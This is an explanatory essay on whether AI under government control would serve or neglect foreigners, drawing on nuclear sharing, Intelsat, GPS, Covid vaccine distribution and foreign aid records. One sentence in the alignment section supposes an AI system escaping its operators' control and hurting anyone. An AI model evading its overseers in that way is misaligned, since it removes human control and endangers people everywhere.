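# How government-controlled AI would treat foreigners: the evidence from aid, shared technology and state AI programmes

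## What it means for AI to answer to a government

Government-controlled AI is artificial intelligence that a government owns, commissions, or controls through contracts, licences or orders. It drew wide attention in the mid-2020s, when the most capable systems began to matter for cyber operations and military planning, and US and Chinese officials took a larger part in deciding who could build and use them. Most of the debate is about whether state control would make AI safer or give a few people too much power. There is less discussion of how much such AI would help people the controlling government does not represent, and how it might harm them. About 96% of the world's people are not citizens of the United States, and about 83% are not citizens of China.

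Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply these terms to AI. The system is the agent, and its principal is the person or body whose instructions and goals its makers intend it to serve. They also treat organizations as agents with goals of their own, and mention in passing the safety and well-being "of its citizens" as an example of a government's goal. A government is therefore both an agent and a principal, since it acts for its citizens, or for whichever group keeps it in power, and the AI acts for it. One agent may also act for several principals who want different things, a complication that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes from economic theory. For example, a model that a company sells to a defence ministry has to answer to at least the company, the ministry and the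 officer using it.

### How much control a state can take

A government can become the principal of an AI system without owning any of it. In 2024, AI governance researchers used the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual process in which the US government adopts a series of measures, from reporting rules to shareholdings, and takes companies over only as a last resort. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 analysis *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum.

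Procurement terms are among the weakest forms of government control over AI. A ministry that buys access to a model can bargain over what the model will do, but the seller can refuse. Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review interprets the dispute as one about who sets the limits. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would protect people anywhere, and probably foreigners most of all, but its ban on surveillance did not cover people outside the United States.

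Licences and access lists go further, because they let officials decide who may use a model at all. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a mild version. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. The scheme is voluntary, and the order, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that same month the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, through an order directed at foreign nationals. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting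 Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that a president can now keep a model off the market without publishing reasons or meeting any fixed threshold. Cato is a libertarian think tank and inclined to see overreach, but it can point to a senior official's statement that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the federal government also holds shares in 41 companies, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. For a foreigner who wants to use a model, licensing may well be a stronger form of government control than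 ownership, although people usually rank them the other way. An official with an export control can tell a company which customers to refuse, which a shareholder with 5% ordinarily cannot do.

Besides holding shares in AI companies, a state can commission or train its own model, which is one aim of sovereign AI programmes. It can also go as far as full nationalization, taking over the companies or merging their work into a single national project, as some proposals recommend. This would be very difficult in the United States, because the leading laboratories are closely tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, and a takeover would raise questions of compensation and constitutional law that courts could not settle quickly. These obstacles would probably matter less if officials came to believe that national survival depended on AI.

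By late 2026 the United States had fought over procurement terms, restricted access to a model and bought a stake in a chipmaker, but it had not taken over a frontier laboratory. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway" and that the laboratories increasingly operate like privately owned but regulated strategic infrastructure.

In China too, the legal owner of a laboratory is a poor guide to whom it answers to. The state can already direct private firms through party channels, model registration, computing allocations and administrative guidance, which the Cairo Review calls "state steering". It therefore has little need to seize the firms, and doing so could drive away the engineers they depend on.

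### Why foreigners come second

The case for expecting such AI to neglect foreigners does not depend on anybody's ill will. It goes like this:

1. Leaders keep office through the support of some group: voters in a democracy, or a party, an army or a family elsewhere.
2. Foreigners, with few exceptions, belong to no such group. They cannot vote a government out and can seldom threaten it in any other way.
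3. Leaders therefore have a constant reason to look after their supporters, and only an occasional or indirect reason to look after foreigners.
4. An AI system that serves a government faithfully pursues the priorities which that government gives it.
5. So the system serves foreigners only so far as the government does.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which has a formal version in selectorate theory, a school of political science. The step describes a tendency, and leaders sometimes act on conviction or answer to voters who care about people abroad. Only the record of what governments do can show how strong the tendency is.

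The American debate over AI profits is weak evidence of the same pattern, since politicians on both the left and the right proposed to share the profits with Americans. Trump defended government stakes in AI companies on the ground that they would make the American people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to claim 50% of every "systemically important" AI company and pay an annual sum to every American (Wu, 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). When Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, he said it would approach consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but listed no foreign government (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The evidence is weak because politicians were addressing their own voters, and a plan to divide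 profits among citizens is compatible with letting the whole world use the product.

### Why better alignment does not change the answer

Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. A well-aligned system is not necessarily good for everyone, as Korinek and Balwit show by distinguishing two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effects on others. It has social alignment when it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

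Direct alignment can fail at three points: the principal may misjudge which goals would bring about what she wants, she may convey them badly, or the system may turn them into the wrong actions. Fixing all three would make the system do exactly what its principal wants, but it would not change whom the principal cares about. In Korinek and Balwit's example, a developer wants a recommendation system to increase user engagement. The system does so, political polarization rises sharply, and the developer carries on. In the same way, an AI system could give a government exactly what it wants while harming foreigners.

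A little algebra makes the point more exact. Suppose that sharing some AI service would bring foreigners a gain *B*, would cost citizens *C*, and would bring citizens a return *R*. Let *w* be the welfare weight of foreigners: how much the government counts a given gain in a foreigner's wellbeing relative to the same gain for a citizen. Then the government shares when

*wB* + *R* > *C*.

At *w* = 1 a foreigner counts as much as a citizen, and at *w* = 0 not at all. If *B* is 100, *C* is 1 and there is no return, any *w* above 0.01 is enough to justify helping. A capable, faithful AI can lower *C* by finding more efficient ways to help, and foreigners may gain a good deal from that alone. They also gain from alignment, since a system that escapes its operators' control can hurt anyone. But the government sets *w*, and the AI applies it unchanged.

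Developers could build in a *w* of their own, and Anthropic tries something similar. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, lists Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the users as the models' principals. The company ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness to any of them, and it wants Claude to care about "humanity as a whole". A model that lived up to this would give some weight to foreigners whatever its government customer preferred. But Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and acknowledges that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it. The Pentagon dispute was also about whether a supplier's values may bind a state, and a government with more control over a model is more likely to choose the model's values itself.

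The definition of social alignment also leaves open how much foreigners' interests count. Korinek and Balwit say the goal should include everyone affected "to the extent that society views this as desirable". If that society is a nation, foreigners' interests count only as far as the nation wants them to.

### How foreigners may benefit all the same

The inequality also shows where foreigners can hope for something. There are four routes.

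Voters may be altruistic. Many people want their government to help strangers abroad, and a government that answers to them will have a *w* above zero. We need evidence to tell how far above zero it is and how steady it stays when money is short.

Sharing may also benefit the country that shares, in which case *R* can be reason enough even if *w* is zero. Foreign customers bring revenue, and allies who depend on a country's AI have a reason to stay allies. Restricting access puts these benefits at risk. The Cairo Review warns that each extension of Washington's discretion over models makes open-source alternatives, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to everyone else. An online essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, suggests a strategic bargain in which the United States and China would promise other countries a share of the wealth from advanced AI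 in return for not building their own. Help given for the sake of a return goes to foreigners who have something to offer, and lasts as long as the return does.

A government also helps foreigners through spillovers, either because it cannot help its own citizens otherwise or because the benefits to its citizens also reach people abroad. Disease control is the standard case, since an outbreak stopped abroad does not arrive at home. Software security may be another. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. When they repair a flaw in a widely used program, the repair protects users in every country.

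The remaining route is law. A treaty or statute can make refusal harder by obliging a government to share or forbidding it to discriminate. How well this works depends on who can enforce the rules and who took part in shaping them. The accord that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September 2026 does not provide for a public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the governments of the Global South as onlookers.

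All this assumes that *w* is zero or more, but toward a rival it may be negative. Because military power is relative, officials may count the rival's gain as their own country's loss. They may then refuse to share even what they could give at no expense to themselves, or accept losses in order to harm the rival. Press reports in June 2026 suggested that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. The same capability can protect foreign users of common software or help attack foreign networks, and the principal chooses which. Outsiders often find it hard to tell a negative weight from ordinary caution. A government that denies a model to a rival may wish the rival's people no harm and simply expect their government to misuse it, though this makes little difference to the people who go without.

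### Two kinds of foreigner

"Foreigner" here means anyone who is not a citizen of the governing state, which includes people in quite different positions. A nurse in Malawi who wants to use an American diagnostic model lives abroad. She pays no American taxes, can rarely bring a case in an American court, and can use the model only if the company and the US government both allow it. An Indian engineer on a work visa in California is a resident non-citizen. He pays taxes and can bring a case in an American court, and his employer and neighbours vote even though he does not. (A few countries, including New Zealand, let permanent residents vote in national elections.) He has more protection than the nurse but also more exposure, because American agencies may use AI to decide his visa or to monitor him, and an export control that applies to foreign nationals can bar him from a model that his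 citizen colleagues can use.

### What would count as evidence

No government has yet controlled an AI system powerful enough to test the argument directly, so the evidence has to come from related cases. The informative cases separate the terms of the inequality. If a government makes a real sacrifice to help foreigners from whom it expects nothing, its *w* is above zero, and the size of the sacrifice gives some idea of how far. If it withholds something it could share without loss or risk, its *w* is close to zero or below. Cases in which sharing was also profitable reveal little about *w*, but they do show how much a government will share out of self-interest alone. Other evidence comes from published rules on whose welfare officials should count, and from the conditions under which states give foreigners access to AI they already control.

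Foreign aid offers the longest and best-measured record, but it measures a government's willingness to give away money that could have gone to its own citizens. Sharing AI can be much cheaper. Once a developer has trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing, although somebody must pay for the chips and electricity to run it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* asks, "How benevolent does one have to be to share a pie that's growing exponentially?" A government too indifferent to fund a clinic abroad might still let the clinic use its software.

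A country that shares its AI may also give up its lead, a loss that can be far greater than any aid budget. The same essay raises the possibility that the first state with a self-improving AI could secure itself permanently and dictate terms to the rest. Officials who believed this would guard the system as they guard weapons designs, and their country's generosity with food aid would be weak evidence of how they would use it.

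## How states shared powerful technologies, 1943 to 2022

States have guarded weapons designs even from foreigners who helped make them. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in working out how to build an atomic bomb. By early 1943 the American project had far outgrown the British one, and its managers had stopped sharing most of their results with the British. Winston Churchill asked Franklin Roosevelt to resume the exchange, and that August they signed the secret Quebec Agreement.

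The Quebec Agreement of 1943 merged Britain's atomic bomb project into the American one. The two countries promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it on anyone else or passing information to a third country. In exchange for access, Churchill gave the United States a veto over Britain's commercial and industrial uses of nuclear energy after the war, even though the two countries were allies fighting the same enemy.

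The arrangement lasted barely longer than the war. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with all foreign countries, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew that the Quebec Agreement existed. News that a British physicist working in Canada had spied for the Soviet Union also hardened opinion against sharing while the bill was before the Senate. Clement Attlee, by then prime minister, protested without success. In January 1947 his government decided to build a British bomb, which Britain tested in October 1952.

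While Congress was debating the McMahon bill, the United States offered to share nuclear technology with all countries, on conditions. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first. Neither side was willing to take the first risk, and by the end of 1946 the Baruch Plan had no prospect of success.

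President Eisenhower made a more modest offer, called Atoms for Peace, to the UN in December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so American secrecy protected less than before. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow civil cooperation, and American research reactors, fuel and training went to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully. The United States gained goodwill, customers for its reactor industry and some say in other countries' programmes. Many of the recipients were poor and had little else to offer. The sharing did more harm than the givers expected, because India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

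Weapons cooperation with Britain resumed only in 1958, when Congress allowed the president to share weapons designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" by itself. Only Britain qualified, having tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957. It therefore got American help only after showing that it could manage without it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also given Washington another reason to want capable allies. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, called the new agreement "the Great Prize". The Soviet Union was no more generous to its main ally, China, which it promised a sample bomb in 1957 before withdrawing the offer in 1959.

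### Intelsat: a share of the satellites, and of the votes

Communications satellites were different because they were of little use to the United States without foreign cooperation. A telephone call by satellite requires an earth station at each end, and in most countries the post office or a state company controlled the telephones. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company whose task, according to its anniversary history (COMSAT 1978), was to set up a global commercial system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable". European governments wanted part of the ownership and some of the manufacturing contracts.

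The result was Intelsat, which eleven countries founded in August 1964 and which had 19 members by the end of that year. Under the interim agreement (British foreign ministry treaty archive, FCDO 1966), members owned the satellites in proportion to what they had paid towards them, and their votes on the governing committee matched their shares. Comsat began with 61% and also managed the system. Newcomers could take at most 17% between them, and every existing member would give up the same fraction of its share, so Comsat could not fall below 61 × 0.83 = 50.6%. The Europeans won one safeguard, which was that an important decision needed votes exceeding the largest member's own by 12.5 percentage points. Comsat could therefore block any decision, but it needed some foreign support to pass an important one.

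The members had agreed to replace these rules within a few years. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a negotiating paper, sets out a scheme that would tie each member's investment share to its use of the satellites and adjust it every year. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, also tied shares to use. It capped any member's vote on the board at 40% and phased out Comsat's role as manager. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s, when Intelsat had more than 100 members. The agreement's preamble, in the United Nations treaty series, gives the aim as service on a "global and non-discriminatory basis".

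Intelsat is perhaps the best example of a leading state giving foreigners a real say over a technology, which is why some recent writers propose it as a model for AI. But votes were allotted by use, so a poor country with few telephones had few votes. From 1965, US policy was also to withhold help from foreign satellite projects that might compete with Intelsat. When France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellites, the United States insisted that they not use the satellites commercially. This strengthened the European case for building the Ariane rocket, which later took much of the launch market from American companies. In 1999 a US Senate report argued that no competitor in a mature market should have the privileges of an intergovernmental body, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

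### GPS: a free signal with an error added

The Global Positioning System (GPS) looks more like a gift. The US military pays for the satellites, anyone with a receiver can use the signal, and an extra user costs nothing. Planners had considered civilian users since 1973, and the Pentagon announced a policy of civilian access in 1981 (Weeden, 2025). After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace in September 1983, killing 269 people, the White House offered the system to civilian aircraft once it became operational (Reagan Library, 1983). President Reagan is usually credited with opening GPS to the world through this offer, but Weeden, a space policy analyst, finds no order that changed the programme as a result. He thinks the statement mainly served to contrast American openness with Soviet hostility, though it also gave later officials a commitment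 to cite.

The public got a less accurate signal than authorized users, because a feature called selective availability added a coded error that authorized users could remove. Official briefing notes, the *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, put the error at around 100 metres. The military switched the feature on in March 1990, set it to zero that September for the Gulf War, when many American troops were carrying civilian receivers, and restored it in July 1991. Civilian agencies disliked the feature. Weeden points out that one federal agency was paying to undo the work of another when the Department of Transportation began building a system to correct the error for aircraft.

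A presidential directive, the *1996 GPS Policy* (1996), promised free service worldwide and an end to the degrading of GPS signals within a decade. The degrading ended in May 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, told the public that the change would serve transport safety, science and commerce around the world. His advisers had given similar reasons in a memo three days earlier, since released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026). European governments were then deciding whether to build their own system, Galileo, and the advisers also wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Clinton's public statement did not mention Galileo.

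The memo also shows that the United States was giving up little. The defence secretary had concluded that degrading the civilian signal had "minimal military utility", and the Pentagon could already block the signal over a chosen region. Clinton told the military to keep the feature in working order in case of an unexpected threat. The US government announced in 2007 that it would buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to the official page *Selective Availability*. Weeden adds that the United States had a security motive for making GPS the world's standard, since countries without a rival system would depend on one that the US military controlled. Europe still built its own system, Galileo. Pace, Frost and colleagues had warned in a 1995 RAND study, *The Global Positioning System*, that the United States would risk the economic and diplomatic benefits of GPS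 if it became an unreliable steward.

GPS is weaker evidence of how much weight the US government gave foreigners' welfare than it may seem. The added error affected a hiker in Colorado as much as a fisherman in Ghana, so the argument in Washington was between soldiers and civilians. American airlines and manufacturers wanted a better signal, and foreigners got it too because it could not practically be limited to Americans.

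### Covid-19 vaccines: who came first

Vaccines were a harder test because each dose sent abroad early in 2021 left one fewer for people at home. Rich countries had begun buying in the spring of 2020, while the vaccines were still in trials, and often from several makers at once because nobody knew which would work. Anthony So and Joshua Woo counted commitments for about 7.5 billion doses by mid-November 2020. Just over half were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's people. The money paid for factories before the trials had succeeded, and those factories later supplied other countries too, so this was not simply hoarding. But the contracts also set the order in which countries would be supplied.

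The United States used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Suppliers of filters, bioreactor bags and other materials had to fill American vaccine orders first. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, publicly asked President Biden to allow exports of raw materials. The US government denied that it had banned exports, but later that month it redirected some of its own filter orders to India. In June it gave up its priority with suppliers for three vaccines it was not using at home.

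American officials also held tens of millions of doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the US regulator never authorized. They lent about 4 million to Mexico and Canada in March 2021, but did not promise doses to other countries until the end of April, when they pledged up to 60 million. Officials were keeping the doses in case other vaccines ran short, and regulators had doubts about quality at the Baltimore plant that made many of them. Without those reasons, withholding doses that Americans could not use would suggest a welfare weight near zero on foreigners.

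India at first did the opposite. By late March 2021 it had exported more than 60 million doses, some of them as gifts, and one of its diplomats told the UN that India had sent more doses abroad than it had given to its own people. Infections in India had been low, but when the Delta variant caused a catastrophic wave that spring, the government stopped nearly all exports. Deliveries to the international sharing scheme did not resume until late November.

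The European Union was more open to vaccine exports than the United States for most of 2021. From the end of January the EU required vaccine makers to get permission to export, after AstraZeneca had fallen behind on its European deliveries. In March Italy used the rule to block a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia. But refusals were very rare, and shipments to the poorer countries in the sharing scheme were exempt. By October, according to the European Commission, factories in the EU had exported more than a billion doses. Most of these doses were sold, and many went to other rich countries.

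The sharing scheme was COVAX, which the World Health Organization (WHO) ran with two vaccine partnerships, Gavi and CEPI. Its founders wanted it to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together, with donors paying for the poorer ones. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 and to cover 20% of people in the countries that relied on donors. Rich countries gave it money but also bought directly from the makers, competing with it for the same doses. In mid-May 2021 UNICEF, which handled deliveries, said that COVAX was about to deliver its 65 millionth dose when it should have been at its 170 millionth. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022.

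*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) gives causes besides India's halt: some countries obtained a larger share of supply, some manufacturers did not meet their contracts with COVAX, and some doses arrived close to their expiry dates. Still, many countries would have had very little without COVAX. By June 2022 it had provided 66% of the 625 million doses that WHO's African region had received, according to figures in *COVID-19 Vaccines*, an article on how fair the first vaccination campaigns were. Those 625 million doses were only 40% of what the region needed to vaccinate 70% of its people.

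### What the delay cost

Watson and colleagues also estimated how many people died because vaccines reached poor countries late. They fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries, excluding China, and then simulated the first year of vaccination as if there had been no vaccines. Many countries record deaths poorly, so the main results use excess deaths, which are deaths above the number normally expected. They estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021 (95% credible interval 19.1 to 20.4 million). High-income countries avoided about 66 deaths per 10,000 people, and low-income countries fewer than 3.

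For the missed targets, they scaled up the rollout in each country that had fallen short until it just reached the target. This adds doses to the world's supply without taking any from other countries. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant here because its model of 152 countries keeps the total supply as it was and changes only who gets it. In the "full sharing" scenario, all countries pool their doses from the start of 2021 and share them in proportion to the number of people still unvaccinated in each country.

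| What the model changes | Further deaths averted by the end of 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Watson and colleagues: the poorer COVAX countries reach 20% coverage, with extra doses | 156,900 (147,800 to 165,400) |
| Watson and colleagues: every country reaches 40% coverage, with extra doses | 599,300 (577,700 to 622,400) |
| Moore and colleagues: full sharing of the same doses, behaviour unchanged | 1.3 million |
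| Moore and colleagues: full sharing, and countries that give up doses lift restrictions more slowly | about 3.6 million (calculated from their rates per 100,000 people) |

Redistributing doses saves more lives than adding more, probably in large part because of timing. Extra doses in a late rollout still arrive late, whereas full sharing gets doses to old people in poor countries before the big waves of 2021. When Moore and colleagues modelled rich countries giving everyone over 40 two doses before sharing, most of the benefit disappeared. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*, which models twenty poorer countries, also finds that timing mattered. With access as early as rich countries had, and no extra doses, these countries could have avoided 6% to 50% of their deaths, depending on the country.

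These figures are all less precise than they look. Watson and colleagues' intervals reflect uncertainty about transmission and vaccine efficacy, but not about how people would have behaved without vaccines or whether the estimates of excess deaths are right. In the poorest countries, their estimate of lives saved was roughly ten times lower when they used officially reported deaths instead. The 1.3 million figure is the median of 100 simulations, with prediction intervals in a supplement. It assumes that people everywhere would have accepted the vaccine at high rates and that health services could have delivered it.

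The 3.6 million figure deserves much less weight. In that version of the model, new variants appear only as past infections add up, so the Delta variant never arises. But samples from India already contained Delta in late 2020, before the sharing would have begun.

Full sharing would also have raised deaths in high-income countries by 22% if people there had behaved as they actually did, or by 16% under a version that sends doses first to the oldest people worldwide. Watson and colleagues put excess deaths in high-income countries at about 2.5 million, so a 22% rise would be about 550,000 more deaths. For the world total to fall by 1.3 million, other countries must then have had about 1.85 million fewer deaths, which is more than three lives saved for each one lost in a rich country. A government that expected these numbers and still refused to share would be giving foreigners a welfare weight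 below about 0.3. This calculation is rough because it combines death estimates from two models, and no government in early 2021 faced the choice so clearly.

Models give conflicting results on whether sharing vaccines early was in the producing country's own interest, as campaigners implied when they said, as they often did, that nobody was safe until everyone was safe. *Optimal COVID-19 Vaccine Sharing Between Two Nations* considers two countries of similar size with travel between them, only one of which makes the vaccine. The producer has the fewest deaths if it cuts travel and keeps every dose until all its own people have had theirs. Sharing reduces the infections that travellers bring in, but the effect is small. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all*, are more hopeful, and so are Moore and colleagues, who expect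 fewer new variants when there are fewer infections worldwide. If the two-country model is closer to the truth, the case for early sharing depended mostly on caring about foreigners.

Many citizens apparently did care about foreigners. Janina Steinert and colleagues ran an experiment in which about 6,000 adults in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden chose which of two people should get a vaccine first. The candidates differed in age, risk of dying, job, and whether they lived in the respondent's own country or in a poor one. In all six countries, respondents favoured the person at higher risk, wherever that person lived. Other things equal, respondents in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden favoured the candidate from the poor country, while Germans favoured the one from Germany. Their governments had meanwhile bought enough vaccine to put their own citizens first. Perhaps the governments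 cared less about foreigners than their voters did, but it is also easy to be generous in a survey, because the answers don't make respondents' own relatives wait.

### Does self-interest explain all of it?

In most of these cases, the state with the technology shared it when it gave up little, when it wanted an ally or a common standard, or when its own people had enough. This explanation fits almost anything, because anyone who looks hard enough can find some return in nearly any gift. The cases are also mostly American. More useful evidence would come from gifts for which the giver gave up a lot, or that went to people who could offer little in return.

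The eradication of smallpox is the best candidate for a case in which states shared technology partly out of concern for foreigners. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine over the next two decades. The United States supplied money and staff, and the two rivals worked together through WHO during the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Both countries gained, because they could stop vaccinating their own people and no longer had to worry about travellers bringing the disease in. But they could not be sure of success, and most of the people they protected lived in countries that could give little in return. However, the vaccine was old, cheap and of no military value, and the campaign cost only about $300 million. The campaign therefore shows that the two states gave some weight to foreigners' welfare,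 but not that the weight was large.

The later donations of Covid vaccines support the same conclusion. The United States had donated nearly 700 million doses by 2023, and the first 500 million it promised were to cost about $3.5 billion. Competition with China, which was selling and donating its own vaccines, was part of the motive, but a government that cared nothing for foreigners could have courted a few useful countries for much less. The large American pledges began in the summer of 2021, after every adult in the United States had become eligible for a vaccine. India was a partial exception to this practice of serving citizens first. It exported vaccines before most Indians had received a dose, but stopped as soon as Indians were dying in large numbers.

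### Copies are cheap and computing is not

AI shares features with several of these technologies. A trained model is easy to copy, so it resembles the GPS signal. A government could give foreigners a weaker version and keep the best for itself, as the United States did with GPS until 2000. Access through a company's servers is as easy to withdraw as a satellite signal over a chosen region. Open weights are more like the reactors supplied under Atoms for Peace, because the giver cannot take them back if the recipient uses them for something else. Officials who worry about weapons will therefore probably prefer to rent out access rather than hand over the model.

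Running a model takes computing capacity, which is scarce, as vaccines were in early 2021. A citizen cannot use the same capacity while a foreigner is using it. A government could allow everyone to have a model but leave foreigners unable to run it, by keeping computing capacity at home or imposing controls on chips.

In one respect, computing may be worse for foreigners than vaccines were. A person needs only a few doses, so in 2021 rich countries had more than they could use, and the large donations followed. Demand for computing may have no such limit. If more computing always benefits citizens, a government that waits until its own people have enough before sharing could wait indefinitely.

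## Foreign aid and its motives, 1947 to 2024

A government could always spend a little more of its money or computing power on its own citizens, yet rich governments have given some money to foreigners every year since the Second World War. The best records come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, whose Development Assistance Committee (DAC) compares what donor governments give. The committee counts official development assistance (ODA), which Our World in Data describes as grants and cheap loans for the development and welfare of poorer countries, excluding military aid. To compare large and small donors, it divides aid by gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents.

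### From the Marshall Plan to the 0.7% target

George Marshall, the US secretary of state, proposed the Marshall Plan in June 1947, and between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under it. This was a little over 1% of American national income a year, a larger share than the United States has given to poorer countries in any year since. Some of the money went to Italy and western Germany, which American troops had been fighting three years before the plan began. But Congress passed the plan weeks after Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia, and its supporters expected a recovered Europe to resist the Soviet Union and buy American goods.

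American aid to poorer countries had a similar purpose. *The Story of Official Development Assistance* (Führer, 1994) lists the countries with major aid programmes under the Mutual Security Act of 1952: South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Thailand, India, Iran, Jordan and Pakistan. Most lay on the edge of the Communist bloc. Britain and France supplied about a third of all official aid in 1960–61, much of it to their colonies and former colonies. Until 1992 France also counted money for its overseas departments as aid, although the people of these departments, which include Martinique and Réunion, are French citizens.

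The idea of an aid target came from the World Council of Churches, which suggested in 1958 that rich countries give 1% of their income. Donors accepted this figure in the 1960s, but it included private investment, which governments could not control. According to the OECD's history of the target, the economist Jan Tinbergen estimated how much outside money poor countries needed to grow at a good rate, and his work led to a proposal of 0.75% for official aid alone. In 1969 an international commission under Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, recommended 0.7%. The UN General Assembly's *International Development Strategy for the Second United Nations Development Decade* (1970) adopted that figure for the mid-1970s, but asked countries only for their "best efforts". The United States said it did not subscribe to specific targets. Clemens and Moss, who traced the number's origins,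 say nobody meant it as the right amount of aid.

Few donors have ever reached the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid. Devex, a news site for aid workers, reports that Sweden reached it in 1974, the Netherlands in 1975, Norway in 1976, Denmark in 1978 and Luxembourg in 2000. Finland met it for one year, 1991, and Britain reached it in 2013.

### Did the share rise as donors grew richer?

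The table shows aid as a percentage of GNI. For all donors together, the 1960 and 2000 figures come from Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts; the 2010 figure comes from Statistics Norway's *Official development assistance. Annual figures. Mill. US Dollar and percentage of GNI*; and the 2024 figure comes from Focus 2030, a French development organization. IndexMundi's *United States* and *Norway* give the national figures up to 2000. The rest come from the OECD's own series.

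| Year | All DAC donors | United States | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 1970 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1980 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 1990 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| 2000 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 2010 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| 2020 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.11 |
| 2024 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 1.02 |

Aid grew as donors became richer, but more slowly than their income. In Voronoi's figures, total aid grew about five and a half times after adjusting for inflation, from $39 billion to $213 billion, while its share of donors' income fell from 0.49% to 0.37%. The donors' combined income must therefore have grown about sevenfold, partly because more countries joined the committee.

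Norway and the United States gave almost the same share of national income in aid in 1970. Twenty years later Norway's share was more than five times as large, though both countries had become much richer. In *Six decades of ODA*, Ahmad, Bosch and colleagues also conclude that growth in donors' income was not the main driver of aid. They credit "political will" and solidarity instead. They work for the OECD, which promotes aid, and "political will" nearly restates what needs explaining, but the figures support their conclusion about income.

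The United States accounted for most of the drop in the 1960s. It then gave more than half of all DAC aid, and its aid as a share of national income fell by about two-fifths over the decade as Congress grew tired of the programme and the Vietnam War took more money. For the next twenty years, the DAC members' combined share stayed between 0.27% and 0.36%, according to an OECD summary reproduced in *A Brief History of Foreign Aid Levels, 1960-2010* (Emmanuel, 2010).

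Aid fell by 16% in real terms between 1993 and 1997, and reached its lowest share of donors' income, 0.22%, around 2001. The OECD summary attributes the decline to budget cuts after the recession of the early 1990s, while the IMF (2005) attributes it to the end of the Cold War. Both probably mattered, but the recession cannot explain why the share stayed so low once growth returned. The American share halved between 1992 and 2000, a period that ended with a long boom and a federal budget surplus. Donors also moved money to the former Communist countries and to places where conflicts had broken out. The superpowers were no longer competing for the support of African governments, and *Long-run Trends and Recent Developments in Official Assistance from Donor Countries* finds that real aid per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell by 40% during the decade, even though Africans had not become less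 poor.

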